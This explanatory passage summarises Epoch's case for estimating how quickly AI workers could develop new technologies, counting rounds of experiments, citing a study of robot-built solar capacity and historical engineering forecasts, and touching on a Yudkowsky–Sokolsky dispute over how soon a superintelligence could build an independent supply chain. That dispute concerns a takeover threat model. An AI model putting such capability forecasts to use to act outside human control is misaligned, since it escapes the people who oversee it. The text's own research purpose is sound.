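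Suppose a technology needs 40 rounds of experiments, one after another. Each round takes two weeks in the laboratory, and people then spend four weeks deciding what to try next. The project takes 240 weeks, or more than four and a half years. AI workers that made each decision instantly would cut this to 80 weeks. If they also chose their tests so well that they needed only ten rounds, it would take 20 weeks. Another million AI workers would help only if they found a way to reduce the number of rounds or shorten the tests. Yudkowsky and Sokolsky would presumably disagree about the number of rounds, but they could compare their estimates with real projects.

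Epoch knows of only one public study of this kind. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that the amount of equipment could double in weeks. At that rate, Sokolsky's 30 years for building an independent supply chain would look much too long, but the rate applies only once the robots exist.

Epoch argues that researchers can make such estimates even though nobody knows exactly what a superintelligence could do. They can start with AI workers who only match the best human experts. If a billion of these workers could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. A negative result would be less conclusive, because smarter workers might still succeed, but researchers would learn which extra abilities were needed.

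Epoch also defends long-range engineering forecasts with historical examples. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide system of communication satellites about 19 years before it became practical. Epoch admits that it picked successful cases. These cases are also better evidence that people can predict what is possible than how long it will take, because Tsiolkovsky's equation gave the speed a rocket could reach but not the number of engines that would fail in testing.

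A detailed plan for developing a dangerous technology could also help someone build it. Researchers could avoid this by starting with harmless technologies that companies are about to attempt with AI. They could publish estimates of how many rounds of tests each would need, then check their accuracy within a few years.
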